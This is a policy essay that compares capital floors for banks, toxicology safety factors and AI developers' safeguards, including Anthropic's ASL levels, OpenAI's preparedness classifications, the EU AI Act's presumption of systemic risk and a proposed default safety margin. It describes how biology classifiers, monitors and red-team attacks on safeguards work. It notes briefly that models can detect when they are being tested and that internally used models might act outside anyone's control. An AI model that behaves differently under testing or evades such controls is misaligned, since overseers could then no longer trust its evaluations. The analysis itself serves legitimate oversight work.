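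The EU's floor is lower for now, at 55% in 2026, and rises in steps to 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, the floor for the German loans would be about €44 billion, so it would not have affected them. Until the end of 2032, the EU also lets banks use a standard weight of 65% instead of 100% for certain companies without a credit rating, if the bank itself estimates their chance of failure at 0.5% or less. If all the German loans in the two safest-looking groups qualified, even a floor of 72.5% would be only about €43 billion. Under this exception, a bank's optimistic estimate can lower the floor that is meant to protect against such estimates.

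The UK published its final rules in January 2026. They take effect in January 2027, with the floor phased in until 2030. The largest American banks have had to calculate their capital with both their own models and the regulators' standard method, and meet the stricter requirement, which leaves them little to gain from a favourable credit model. In March 2026, US regulators proposed to drop internal models for credit risk, which would make a general floor largely unnecessary. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve is due to vote on the final version on 10 December.

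The US proposal would keep internal models for trading risk. Arnal and Lannoo warn that a bank could in some cases use the standard figure for this risk whenever it is lower than the figure from its own model. The standard figure would then act as a ceiling instead of a floor, so the bank's own evidence could reduce its requirement but never raise it above the standard, as if a chemical company could submit only its favorable studies.

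### The banks' case against standard weights

Banks reply that standard weights are crude and so encourage bad lending. This was the main complaint about the first Basel agreement of 1988, which sorted loans into a few broad categories. If a solid company and a shaky one both get a weight of 100%, the bank needs €8 of capital for every €100 it lends to either. If it expects to earn €0.50 on the solid company after likely losses and €1.10 on the shaky one, its return on capital is about 6% from the solid company and 14% from the shaky one, so it prefers the shaky one. The modelled requirements for the safest and riskiest groups in the German table are €1.90 and €13.50. With those requirements, the returns are 26% and 8%, and the bank prefers the solid company.

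A floor brings back part of the problem because, when it determines a bank's total, lending another €100 to either company requires €5.80 of capital, whatever the bank knows about them. The European Banking Federation, a trade group, has asked the European Commission to make the floor more sensitive to risk and, less urgently, to reduce it. The Commission raised both options in a 2026 consultation on the competitiveness of European banks.

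The complaint is partly valid. Behn and colleagues found that banks with models shifted their lending towards companies that looked safe, as regulators had hoped, but the banks understated the risk of those companies most. Arnal and Lannoo doubt the banks' further claim that the floor will hold back lending. They see no evidence that capital requirements have done so in the euro area, and suspect that many banks mainly want to keep an advantage their models used to give them. Better standard weights would address much of the valid part of the complaint, because officials can use published accounts or outside ratings to distinguish safer companies from riskier ones without relying on the bank's opinion.

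### When to limit displacement

Any limit on how far evidence can lower a default will penalise some firms whose evidence is right. Suppose the standard capital requirement for a loan is €8, a bank's model puts it at €4, and the rules don't allow it to fall below €5.80. If the model is right, the bank holds €1.80 more than it needs. If the true figure is €8, the limit makes up €1.80 of a €4 shortfall. When a missing euro of capital does three times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the limit is worth having if more than a quarter of such low figures are wrong. If the two errors are equally harmful, more than half would have to be wrong.

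That share depends largely on who can check the evidence. Health Canada cut the total safety factor for the solvent 2-butoxyethanol to one twenty-fifth of its earlier value after tests on human and rat blood cells. A floor of 72.5% would have blocked most of that reduction and protected hardly anyone, because any competent laboratory could repeat the tests. By contrast, a bank assesses its own borrowers using private information and judgement. It gains from every error that understates their risk, and it may take years of failed loans to prove the assessment wrong. A stricter initial standard of proof, like those that scientists debated over chloroform, would not have solved this. The German models passed their examination, and the errors were worst in the loans that banks made after the rules changed.

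## AI safeguards and presumptions that already yield to evidence

In May 2025, the AI developer Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4, with extra protections against people who might use it to build weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic could decide for itself whether the evidence justified relaxing this cautious default, whereas a bank that wants a lower capital requirement has to convince its supervisor. The European Union's AI Act has a more familiar kind of legal default, which presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise.

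### Protections that Claude Opus 4 might not have needed

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it introduced in a voluntary policy in 2023. ASL-2 was the ordinary level. The company designed ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied to Opus 4, ASL-2 was enough only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from that threshold. To use ASL-2, the company therefore needed rule-out evidence, which is evidence strong enough to show that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability. If the tests were inconclusive, the stricter ASL-3 safeguards applied.

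The tests were mostly about biology. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, long virology tasks, questions about bioweapons, and attempts to design DNA that would pass DNA sellers' screening. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a more lifelike test, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group used only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, and the average score was 25% without Claude and 63% with Claude Opus 4.

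A better written plan doesn't show how many of these people could have carried it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 also clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the other tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. The company concluded that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that the model had done so. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, had improved more modestly and stayed under the ASL-2 standard, so the tests did affect which safeguards a model received.

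Anthropic also said in the announcement that it might remove or adjust the protections if further evaluation showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. It did not name a score or type of study that would be enough, whereas WHO's manual on uncertainty factors gives chemical companies a rough number of volunteers to recruit. The announcement's condition was also looser than the policy's, which requires a model to be sufficiently far from the threshold. A model just below the threshold would meet the first condition but not the second.

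### What the protections cost

ASL-3 had separate measures against misuse and theft. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that read users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. It also monitored conversations afterwards, paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and set up exemptions for vetted users. To prevent model theft, it introduced more than 100 security controls. Two people have to approve any access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and limits on outgoing data make the weights harder to copy unnoticed. About 5.2% of staff worked on security or closely related work.

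Anthropic did not give the total cost in dollars. It expected the classifiers to add "moderate" computing costs and sometimes to block legitimate questions. Anthropic (2026) later called the costs to its business reasonable. This default was therefore probably fairly mild for a developer with billions in revenue, and removing it from Opus 4 would have brought little benefit. The company also expected its next models to need the same protections and wanted to practise on Opus 4. Most of the security work would have stayed in place whatever the follow-up tests showed.

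So the policy gave Anthropic a stronger reason to build safeguards than to prove them unnecessary. It may still have led to better tests, because Anthropic had to decide whether each model crossed the threshold. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed one human trial of this kind by Anthropic and none by six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI had run a written trial with an older model, GPT-4, in early 2024. With only one company's record, we can't separate the effect of the policy from the interests of the people who wrote it.

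The default also depends on the company following it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that contractors used Claude without the biology classifiers for eleven months, citing a report Anthropic published in August 2026. Contractors are a smaller danger than the general public, but the lapse suggests that a developer policing itself can miss a gap in its safeguards for a long time.

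### OpenAI's precaution and its exception

OpenAI made a similar choice two months after Anthropic. Its Preparedness Framework, also a voluntary policy, requires stronger safeguards for a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, broadly meaning that it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached the threshold. It did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model in August. The safeguards resembled Anthropic's. Automated monitors checked conversations about biology, and OpenAI could ban users who sought dangerous help.

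Open-weight models are a different case because anyone can download the weights, run the model without monitors, and retrain it to stop refusing. OpenAI wanted to publish one called gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but a precautionary High classification would have been hard to reconcile with publishing it. Its researchers therefore trained the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology, gave it web browsing, and compared it with other models (Wallace et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Even then it did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High, and OpenAI published the weights.

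The gpt-oss-120b case is about as clean an example of rule-out evidence as AI has produced, and the inequality for a firm deciding whether to test helps explain it. With ChatGPT agent, favourable evidence would have saved OpenAI the cost of some monitoring. With gpt-oss-120b, the default was in effect no release, so favourable evidence would let OpenAI release the model at all. The models also differed in capability, which matters at least as much, because no amount of testing would have produced rule-out evidence for a model that really was dangerous.

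In February 2026 OpenAI extended the precautionary approach to cybersecurity when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in that category without definitive evidence that the model could carry out attacks from start to finish. An internal group reviews the evidence for such classifications and advises the company's leaders, who decide. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a developer could relax its safeguards without new evidence about its own model.

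### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices with AI models succeed at hands-on laboratory work, which written plans and quizzes can't show. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. A randomly chosen half could use AI models, and the other half had the internet with AI blocked. The models, which included Opus 4, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers.

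Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. Nobody taught them any biology. They received only goals, an equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of which were irrelevant. The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

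Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of those without AI), and this difference was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. AI users also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a model that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

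Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when they had to choose DNA fragments, the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Two in five AI users never uploaded a picture to the model.

The result is less reassuring about the summer of 2025 than it first appears, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise completion from 6.6% to about 12%. A null result would occur about 95% of the time if AI makes no difference and 64% of the time if it doubles the odds. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should therefore lower their probability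 of a doubling only from 50% to 40% (0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95)).

The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. GPT-5 became available only in the sixth week, and Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. Newer models make fewer mistakes with sequences, the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker could add specialised biology tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. However, the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so completing the tasks would not have amounted to making a weapon.

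### When the evidence arrives too late

Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. That month Anthropic explained that biology had fallen into a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the result was still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared before the trial ended.

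A boron study was still useful years later because boron had not changed, but a slow AI study can lose its value before it is finished. Suppose lifting a safeguard would be worth $2 million a month to a developer, and each model is its best for six months. A one-month test could earn the developer up to $10 million. An eight-month laboratory trial would earn it nothing on that model, even if the trial were free and its result perfect. Developers therefore have more reason to pay for quick tests, but those tests can no longer rule anything out.

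Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever competitors did. The rewritten policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't promise to meet the industry recommendations alone. Under those recommendations, as set out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), developers should make a strong argument that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument can include good safeguards as well as rule-out evidence. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

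Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The company must get an outside review of a periodic Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. A trust that oversees the company can also request a review. Reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't block a release. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the think tank GovAI thought the new reports made the company more transparent but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own statements about itself.

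Outside reviewers do sometimes disagree. The evaluation organisation METR examined the February 2026 argument that Anthropic's models posed very little risk by automating research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review did not concern biology, but it shows what an informed reader with access to unpublished material can add.

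Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have lifted a leading model's biology safeguards on the basis of later tests showing that it didn't need them. The closest case came in August 2026, when Anthropic narrowed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. It had released this more powerful model with almost all biology questions blocked, and questions flagged by a classifier went to a weaker model instead. This affected many users with harmless questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Within weeks, the company consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's training rules, and checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut the number of diverted questions by about 85%.

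This default inconvenienced paying customers and quickly led to research that reduced it. But the research was about which questions are harmless, and Anthropic still believed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Similarly, the EPA was satisfied by a chemical company's photographs of sealed equipment, which did not show that the powder was safe. Anthropic also deliberately kept a safety margin in which the classifier blocks questions that are very probably benign, and it continued to block professional work in virology and toxicology.

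### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the company treats its strongest models as having reached this threshold. A model reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

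Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because of doubt, but doubt has not stopped it from placing later models below the second threshold, CB-2. In June 2026, it called its finding that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2 a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, with "some uncertainty", and about Mythos 5.2 in November. Under the reasoning it had used for Opus 4, that much doubt might well have been enough to count the threshold as crossed.

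*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes part of the November evidence. In two exercises with 16 participants each, 13 participants in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But none of the resulting reports scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was or which technical details mattered.

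Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below the threshold but objected to the method. Each model scores a little higher than the last, and Anthropic hasn't said what score would meet the threshold. Without a number fixed beforehand, a rise from 8.4 days to 15 can look like modest progress, and so can the next rise. Mowshowitz also doubted that these tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had criticised a revision that narrowed CB-2 to replacing scarce experts, because a model might help create a new weapon in other ways.

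Outside reviewers of the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 had more specific complaints. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but noted that the evaluations may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human researchers in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate what it can do. Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had let outsiders test a version of the model for other risks.

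These weaknesses would matter more if the label determined the public version's safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable, which anyone can use, has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial research can apply for Mythos. If Mythos 5.2 had crossed CB-2, Anthropic would, under its plan, have applied protections of at least ASL-3 strength to a wider range of uses, but Fable already blocks much professional biology. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that the company had introduced protections for both kinds of weapon although it judged that only one threshold had been reached. The company thus kept some caution in its safeguards after dropping it from the classification, but that caution is voluntary and the company can withdraw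 it.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act's presumption is binding on every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Computing power is easy to measure and roughly indicates how capable a model is, so the Act uses it where better evidence is missing. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives:

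6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

This developer would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It would also have to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. If the model had half as many parameters, it would fall below the threshold, and these duties would apply only if the Commission designated it.

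Along with its notification, the developer can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally does not pose systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects these arguments, the classification stands. The Act is concerned with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the obvious evidence is test results showing that the model is much less capable than they are. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines point to benchmark scores and other information about the model's actual or likely capabilities. A developer that notifies the Commission before training is complete may have only forecasts.

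This presumption is unusual because it compares a model with the leading ones, so a model looks less advanced each time a competitor releases a better one. A developer could therefore find the presumption easier to rebut in 2027 than in 2025 with no new evidence about its own model. By contrast, a rat study of boron does not become more favourable when a more toxic substance is discovered. Judging models relative to the leaders makes sense if the leading models cause most of the danger. It makes less sense for a fixed threat, since a model that could help a novice make a known weapon can still do so after better models are released.

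No company appears to have publicised an attempt to rebut the presumption. A private attempt could easily go unnoticed, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the arguments it receives. Developers also have good reason not to try, since winning would officially establish that their product is well behind the best, which is awkward to explain to customers and investors.

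The savings may be small too. Suppose that the duties for systemic-risk models cost a developer €5 million, including €2 million for evaluating the model. Rebutting the presumption would require much the same evaluation, plus €500,000 for lawyers and analysts. A successful rebuttal would therefore save at most €3 million before those fees. With a one in five chance of success, the attempt is worth at most 0.2 × €3 million − €0.5 million, or €100,000. A company that already tests its models and protects them from theft would save even less. Developers might prefer to train a smaller model that stays under the threshold, which would give the regulator no new information.

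The presumption probably leads to more testing by requiring it than by giving developers a reason to rebut the presumption. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already evaluating their models for dangerous capabilities before the duties took effect in August 2025. The law is more likely to have changed what less careful developers do. A developer whose model was trained with just under 10^25 operations still has little legal reason to look for dangerous capabilities, like chemical manufacturers under the original TSCA. The Commission can designate such a model on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users, but needs evidence to do so.

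### A safety margin without a number

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several others signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, then leave a safety margin when they judge whether a model stays within it. The margin has to suit the risk and allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that testers fail to bring out everything it can do, or that users get around the safeguards.

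These are sensible things to allow for, and the second is what worried the reviewers of Mythos 5.1. But the Code sets no figure for the margin. Each developer chooses its own and explains the choice in a report to the Commission's AI Office, along with the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. Better evidence could justify a smaller margin, but a developer with poor evidence can also propose a small one, and the AI Office then has to explain why it is too small. In toxicology, by contrast, a company without data starts from a default factor of 100 and needs evidence to reduce it.

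The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer between its tests and the threshold of concern. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, saying in the policy's change log that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. That is true, but it was equally true of food additives when the FDA's scientists settled on a hundredfold margin. An imprecise default can still be useful if it errs on the safe side and people can replace it. Anthropic replaced the buffer with a general requirement to estimate informally how much further research would improve a model, and outsiders can't easily check such an estimate.

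Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the main duties or giving misleading answers to its requests. These powers make it riskier to hide an unfavourable test, since the Commission can ask for the results and run the test again. They could also make a small safety margin harder to defend. The Commission would need testers who can elicit as much capability from a model as its developer can, and would have to finish testing before the next model replaces it.

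## Whether AI developers should face margins that only evidence can reduce

A regulator could set a default safety margin for AI developers, whereas the EU's Code of Practice lets each developer choose its own. The regulator would set a limit on the yearly probability of a specified harm, and a developer would have to multiply its own estimate of that probability by a default factor before comparing it with the limit. If the result exceeded the limit, the developer could not offer the model to the general public. The developer could use a smaller factor only after outside reviewers had accepted evidence about that model.

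### A margin of ten

In an invented example, the harm is an epidemic that kills at least a million people and that its makers could not have started without the model. The limit is a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. The developer expects three serious groups a year to try to misuse its model. It thinks that each has a 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguards, and that a group that gets past them has a 1% chance of succeeding because of the model's help. The yearly probability is about

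3 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00003

This is 3 in 100,000, less than a third of the limit. A default factor of 10 raises it to 3 in 10,000, three times the limit, so the developer cannot release the model to everyone.

The regulator splits the factor of 10 into two factors of 3.16, much as WHO splits its factor of 100, so the developer can study one problem at a time. One factor allows for capability that the developer's tests missed, which would make the 1% too low. The other allows for safeguards that fail more often than the developer expects.

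To check for missed capability, outside specialists might spend weeks trying to get more out of the model than the developer did, and conclude that the true figure is at most 1.5 times the developer's. Testers might also make 10,000 realistic attempts to get past the safeguards. If ten succeed, the measured failure rate is 0.1%, as the developer expected, and the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.17%. The regulator might then add a little for safety and accept a factor of 1.8.

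| Evidence accepted | Factor for missed capability | Factor for safeguard failure | Total factor | Yearly risk per 10,000 | Attempts a year the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 | 3.00 | 1.0 |
| Capability only | 1.5 | 3.16 | 4.74 | 1.42 | 2.1 |
| Safeguards only | 3.16 | 1.8 | 5.69 | 1.71 | 1.8 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 0.81 | 3.7 |

Neither study is enough by itself. If each has a 60% chance of success, the developer has a 36% chance of getting both results, so it might decide not to start. It could avoid this problem by first offering the model only to vetted organisations. It would then expect one serious attempt a year instead of three and, as the last column shows, would just meet the limit with the full factor of 10. One successful study would then let it admit more customers, and the second would allow a general release.

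The developer could also leave the factor unchanged and improve its safeguards until its own estimate fell to 1 in 100,000. The regulator would learn less about the model, but the model would be safer if the new estimate was right.

### Five premises

The argument for such a margin has five premises:

1. Developers can produce the missing evidence more cheaply than anyone else.
2. The margin costs them enough to make the evidence worth paying for.
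3. Tests exist that could justify a smaller factor.
4. Outsiders can check the results.
5. Developers can't escape the margin by moving abroad or by using their models only internally.

Developers can get most of the evidence more easily than anyone else. They hold the version of the model without safeguards and the records of what users ask, and they employ the engineers who built the protections. But an intelligence agency probably knows more about how many groups want to start an epidemic. A factor for uncertainty about that number would restrict models without leading developers to learn much, so the regulator would do better to supply the figure of three attempts itself. Trials of what novices can do in a laboratory with AI produce results that bear on every company's models, so each company would rather let a competitor pay for them, as with boron.

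Whether a developer will pay for studies to reduce the margin depends on how much it can still earn under the restriction. Suppose it would earn $40 million a month from a general release and $10 million from vetted customers alone, and that a newer model will replace this one after six months. The two studies together cost $10 million and take two months, leaving four months of extra sales. Counting only the 0.36 chance that both succeed, they are worth 0.36 × $30 million × 4, or about $43 million, so the developer would run them. If vetted customers already brought in $35 million a month, the studies would be worth only about $7 million, and the developer would accept the restriction. Similarly, the extra protections on Claude Opus 4 cost Anthropic too little to make it worth proving them unnecessary.

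### What tests can show

Tests of safeguards are better developed than tests of capability. Anyone with access can attack a safeguard thousands of times and count the failures. But the count can be misleading because the failures may not be independent. Ten successful attacks in 10,000 attempts might all use one trick that works nearly every time, and once somebody posts it online, every attacker can use it. A regulator would therefore also want to know how long testers took to find the trick and how quickly the developer could block it.

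OpenAI's effort to make an open-weight model as dangerous as possible before releasing it is a good precedent for testing capability. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, described methods as still "nascent and ad hoc" and found no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

Some safety engineers think most of the evidence should come from earlier in development than the tests at release. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in a test. A test such as firing birds at the engine is only one step in the argument. On this view, a developer that wanted a smaller factor should also show what it did earlier,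 for example how it changed the model's training to limit dangerous knowledge. That seems right for capability, where the worry is that the tests missed something.

No test can confirm the yearly probability itself. If the true risk were 3 in 10,000 a year, the chance of ten years without an epidemic would still be 99.7%. A supervisor can eventually compare a bank's predictions with its failed loans, but a regulator could wait decades without learning whether the AI developer's estimate was ten times too low.

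### Who can check the evidence

Outsiders can at least repeat a test of a model's safeguards within days or weeks, as they could repeat the blood-cell tests on 2-butoxyethanol, but they need access to the model, including versions without safeguards. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the rules in Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US. They found that as of February 2025 none fully required an independent risk assessment, though China, the EU and South Korea partly did.

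Under newer laws, regulators still often have to rely on the company's own account. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that California and New York require large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but not the underlying test data. Such a summary would be a poor basis for cutting a safety factor from 10 to 2.7.

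The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that licensed verifiers would judge whether the very largest developers' safety practices are adequate. Other large developers would only need certification that they follow their chosen framework. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft on which the bill is based would have given verifiers "sufficient access to company materials" and had them report to a federal AI standards centre.

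Access to a developer's test results can also overwhelm officials. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) draws on earlier research about information capture, in which companies gain control over a decision through the volume and complexity of what they submit. Ten thousand pages of test results could leave a small team of officials no better informed than if they had received none. Agreeing on a short list of accepted tests before the developer runs them would help both sides.

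### Moving abroad and staying indoors

If the margin applies to every model sold in a country, a developer gains little by moving its offices abroad. To avoid the margin, it would also have to give up its customers there, which few companies would do in a market the size of the United States or the EU. The margin would still give limited protection, because an attacker can use a model that its developer offers only in other countries. The EU can collect a levy on foreign steel at the border, but a downloaded model doesn't pass through customs. A national margin would therefore give domestic developers good reason to gather evidence but do little about open-weight models from abroad.

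Internal use is a bigger gap. Kwon and Casper describe companies that use their own models with fewer safeguards than customers get. Some of these models comply with any request, and some can change the company's code or start training runs. A developer that can't yet sell a model can still profit by having it write software and do research. A margin that applied only to release would put less pressure on the companies that gain most from internal use, and would encourage them to keep strong models internal, where outsiders can see least.

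Existing rules have the same weakness. Under the EU's Code, developers must give the regulator a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market. A federal bill from 2025 would forbid developers from deploying a model that doesn't comply, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers do cover internal use, according to a summary from the Office of Lori Trahan (2026).

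A margin for internal use would need its own limit and its own tests, because the main dangers inside a company are that somebody steals the model, an employee misuses it, or the model acts outside anyone's control. Even ten thousand attempts by strangers to get past a public chatbot's filters provide almost no evidence about these dangers.

### Objections and replies

Nobody has data showing that 10 is the right factor. It is too strict if developers usually underestimate the risk by half, and far too lax if they are often wrong by a factor of 100. AI regulators could check the factor against experience, as toxicologists later did with theirs. They would record what each developer concluded about a model before release and what outsiders later got it to do. After twenty or thirty models, they would have some basis for changing the default.

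A more serious problem is that the developer's 1%, the number that the factor multiplies, is partly a guess. A toxicologist starts from a dose in an animal experiment that another laboratory can repeat. A developer that expects its estimate to be multiplied by 10 can report 0.3% instead of 1%. The yearly risk then comes to 0.9 in 10,000 even with the full factor, so the model meets the limit without any new study. German banks understated their estimates in much this way when lower figures reduced the capital they had to hold.

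Officials could apply the margin to something testers can measure. If they think a capable group would spend 100 hours attacking the safeguards, they could require the safeguards to hold for 1,000 hours of expert attack. A developer could then argue for fewer hours by showing that professional testers find weaknesses faster than real attackers do. This rule loses the direct link to a yearly probability, but it is probably better because a developer can't meet it by adjusting a guess.

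Models can often detect when someone is testing them, according to Bommasani and colleagues. A regulator should therefore reduce the margin less for a good test result than it would if models behaved the same way whether or not they were being tested.

Large companies can also afford proof more easily than small ones. Studies that cost $10 million take 0.1% of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, and 20% from one that earns $50 million. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) would address this by starting with the largest companies, such as those whose systems affect more than a million people. They concede that a small company can build a very risky system. The developer's size hardly matters for the epidemic in the example. It would be better to apply the margin to any model above a certain level of capability and subsidise the tests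 for small developers. A regulator should also be wary when the leading companies propose the list of tests, because expensive tests keep out competitors.

Delay also has costs, which can exceed its benefits. Suppose a model would bring the public $50 million of benefits a month, and the margin blocks its release for four months, which costs $200 million. If each life is worth $10 million, an epidemic that kills a million people does $10 trillion of harm. The delay is then worth its cost if the true yearly risk is above 6 in 100,000, which is twice the developer's estimate. So the case for waiting depends on how likely the developer is to have underestimated the risk by more than a factor of two.

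For a smaller attack that would kill 1,000 people, the same delay is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is above 6%. A tenfold margin that can stop a release therefore makes sense for catastrophes, but it makes very little sense for ordinary accidents unless the wait is short or the restriction is light. In either case, letting vetted customers use the model during the tests reduces the losses from the delay.

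Waiting until after release to act can also hurt people. Malgieri and Pasquale give the example of Replika, a companion chatbot that Italy's data protection authority blocked in 2023. Many users had come to depend on it and were distressed to lose it. Malgieri and Pasquale think the ban was right, but if the company had been required to prove its case before release, fewer people would have been attached to the product when the regulator objected.

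### Where others would put the burden of proof

Malgieri and Pasquale have made the most direct case for putting the burden on developers. In an earlier version of their work, *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), they called the idea "unlawfulness by default". Under their proposal, a company could not sell a high-risk AI system until it had shown that the system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and open to correction. They argue that regulators have far fewer resources than the companies they watch, and that companies treat modest fines as a cost of doing business. Licence fees could pay for better regulators, as drug companies' fees help to fund the FDA.

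A margin suits questions of how much risk a system poses, but some conditions of the licence Malgieri and Pasquale propose are about what the system is for. They are mainly concerned with uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Researchers have found, for example, that the way people move a computer mouse may reveal early signs of Parkinson's disease. Malgieri and Pasquale would let a doctor use this to diagnose patients early, but would refuse a licence to a company that wanted to use it to discriminate against people with the disease. Better data on accuracy would not help that company get a licence, and shouldn't.

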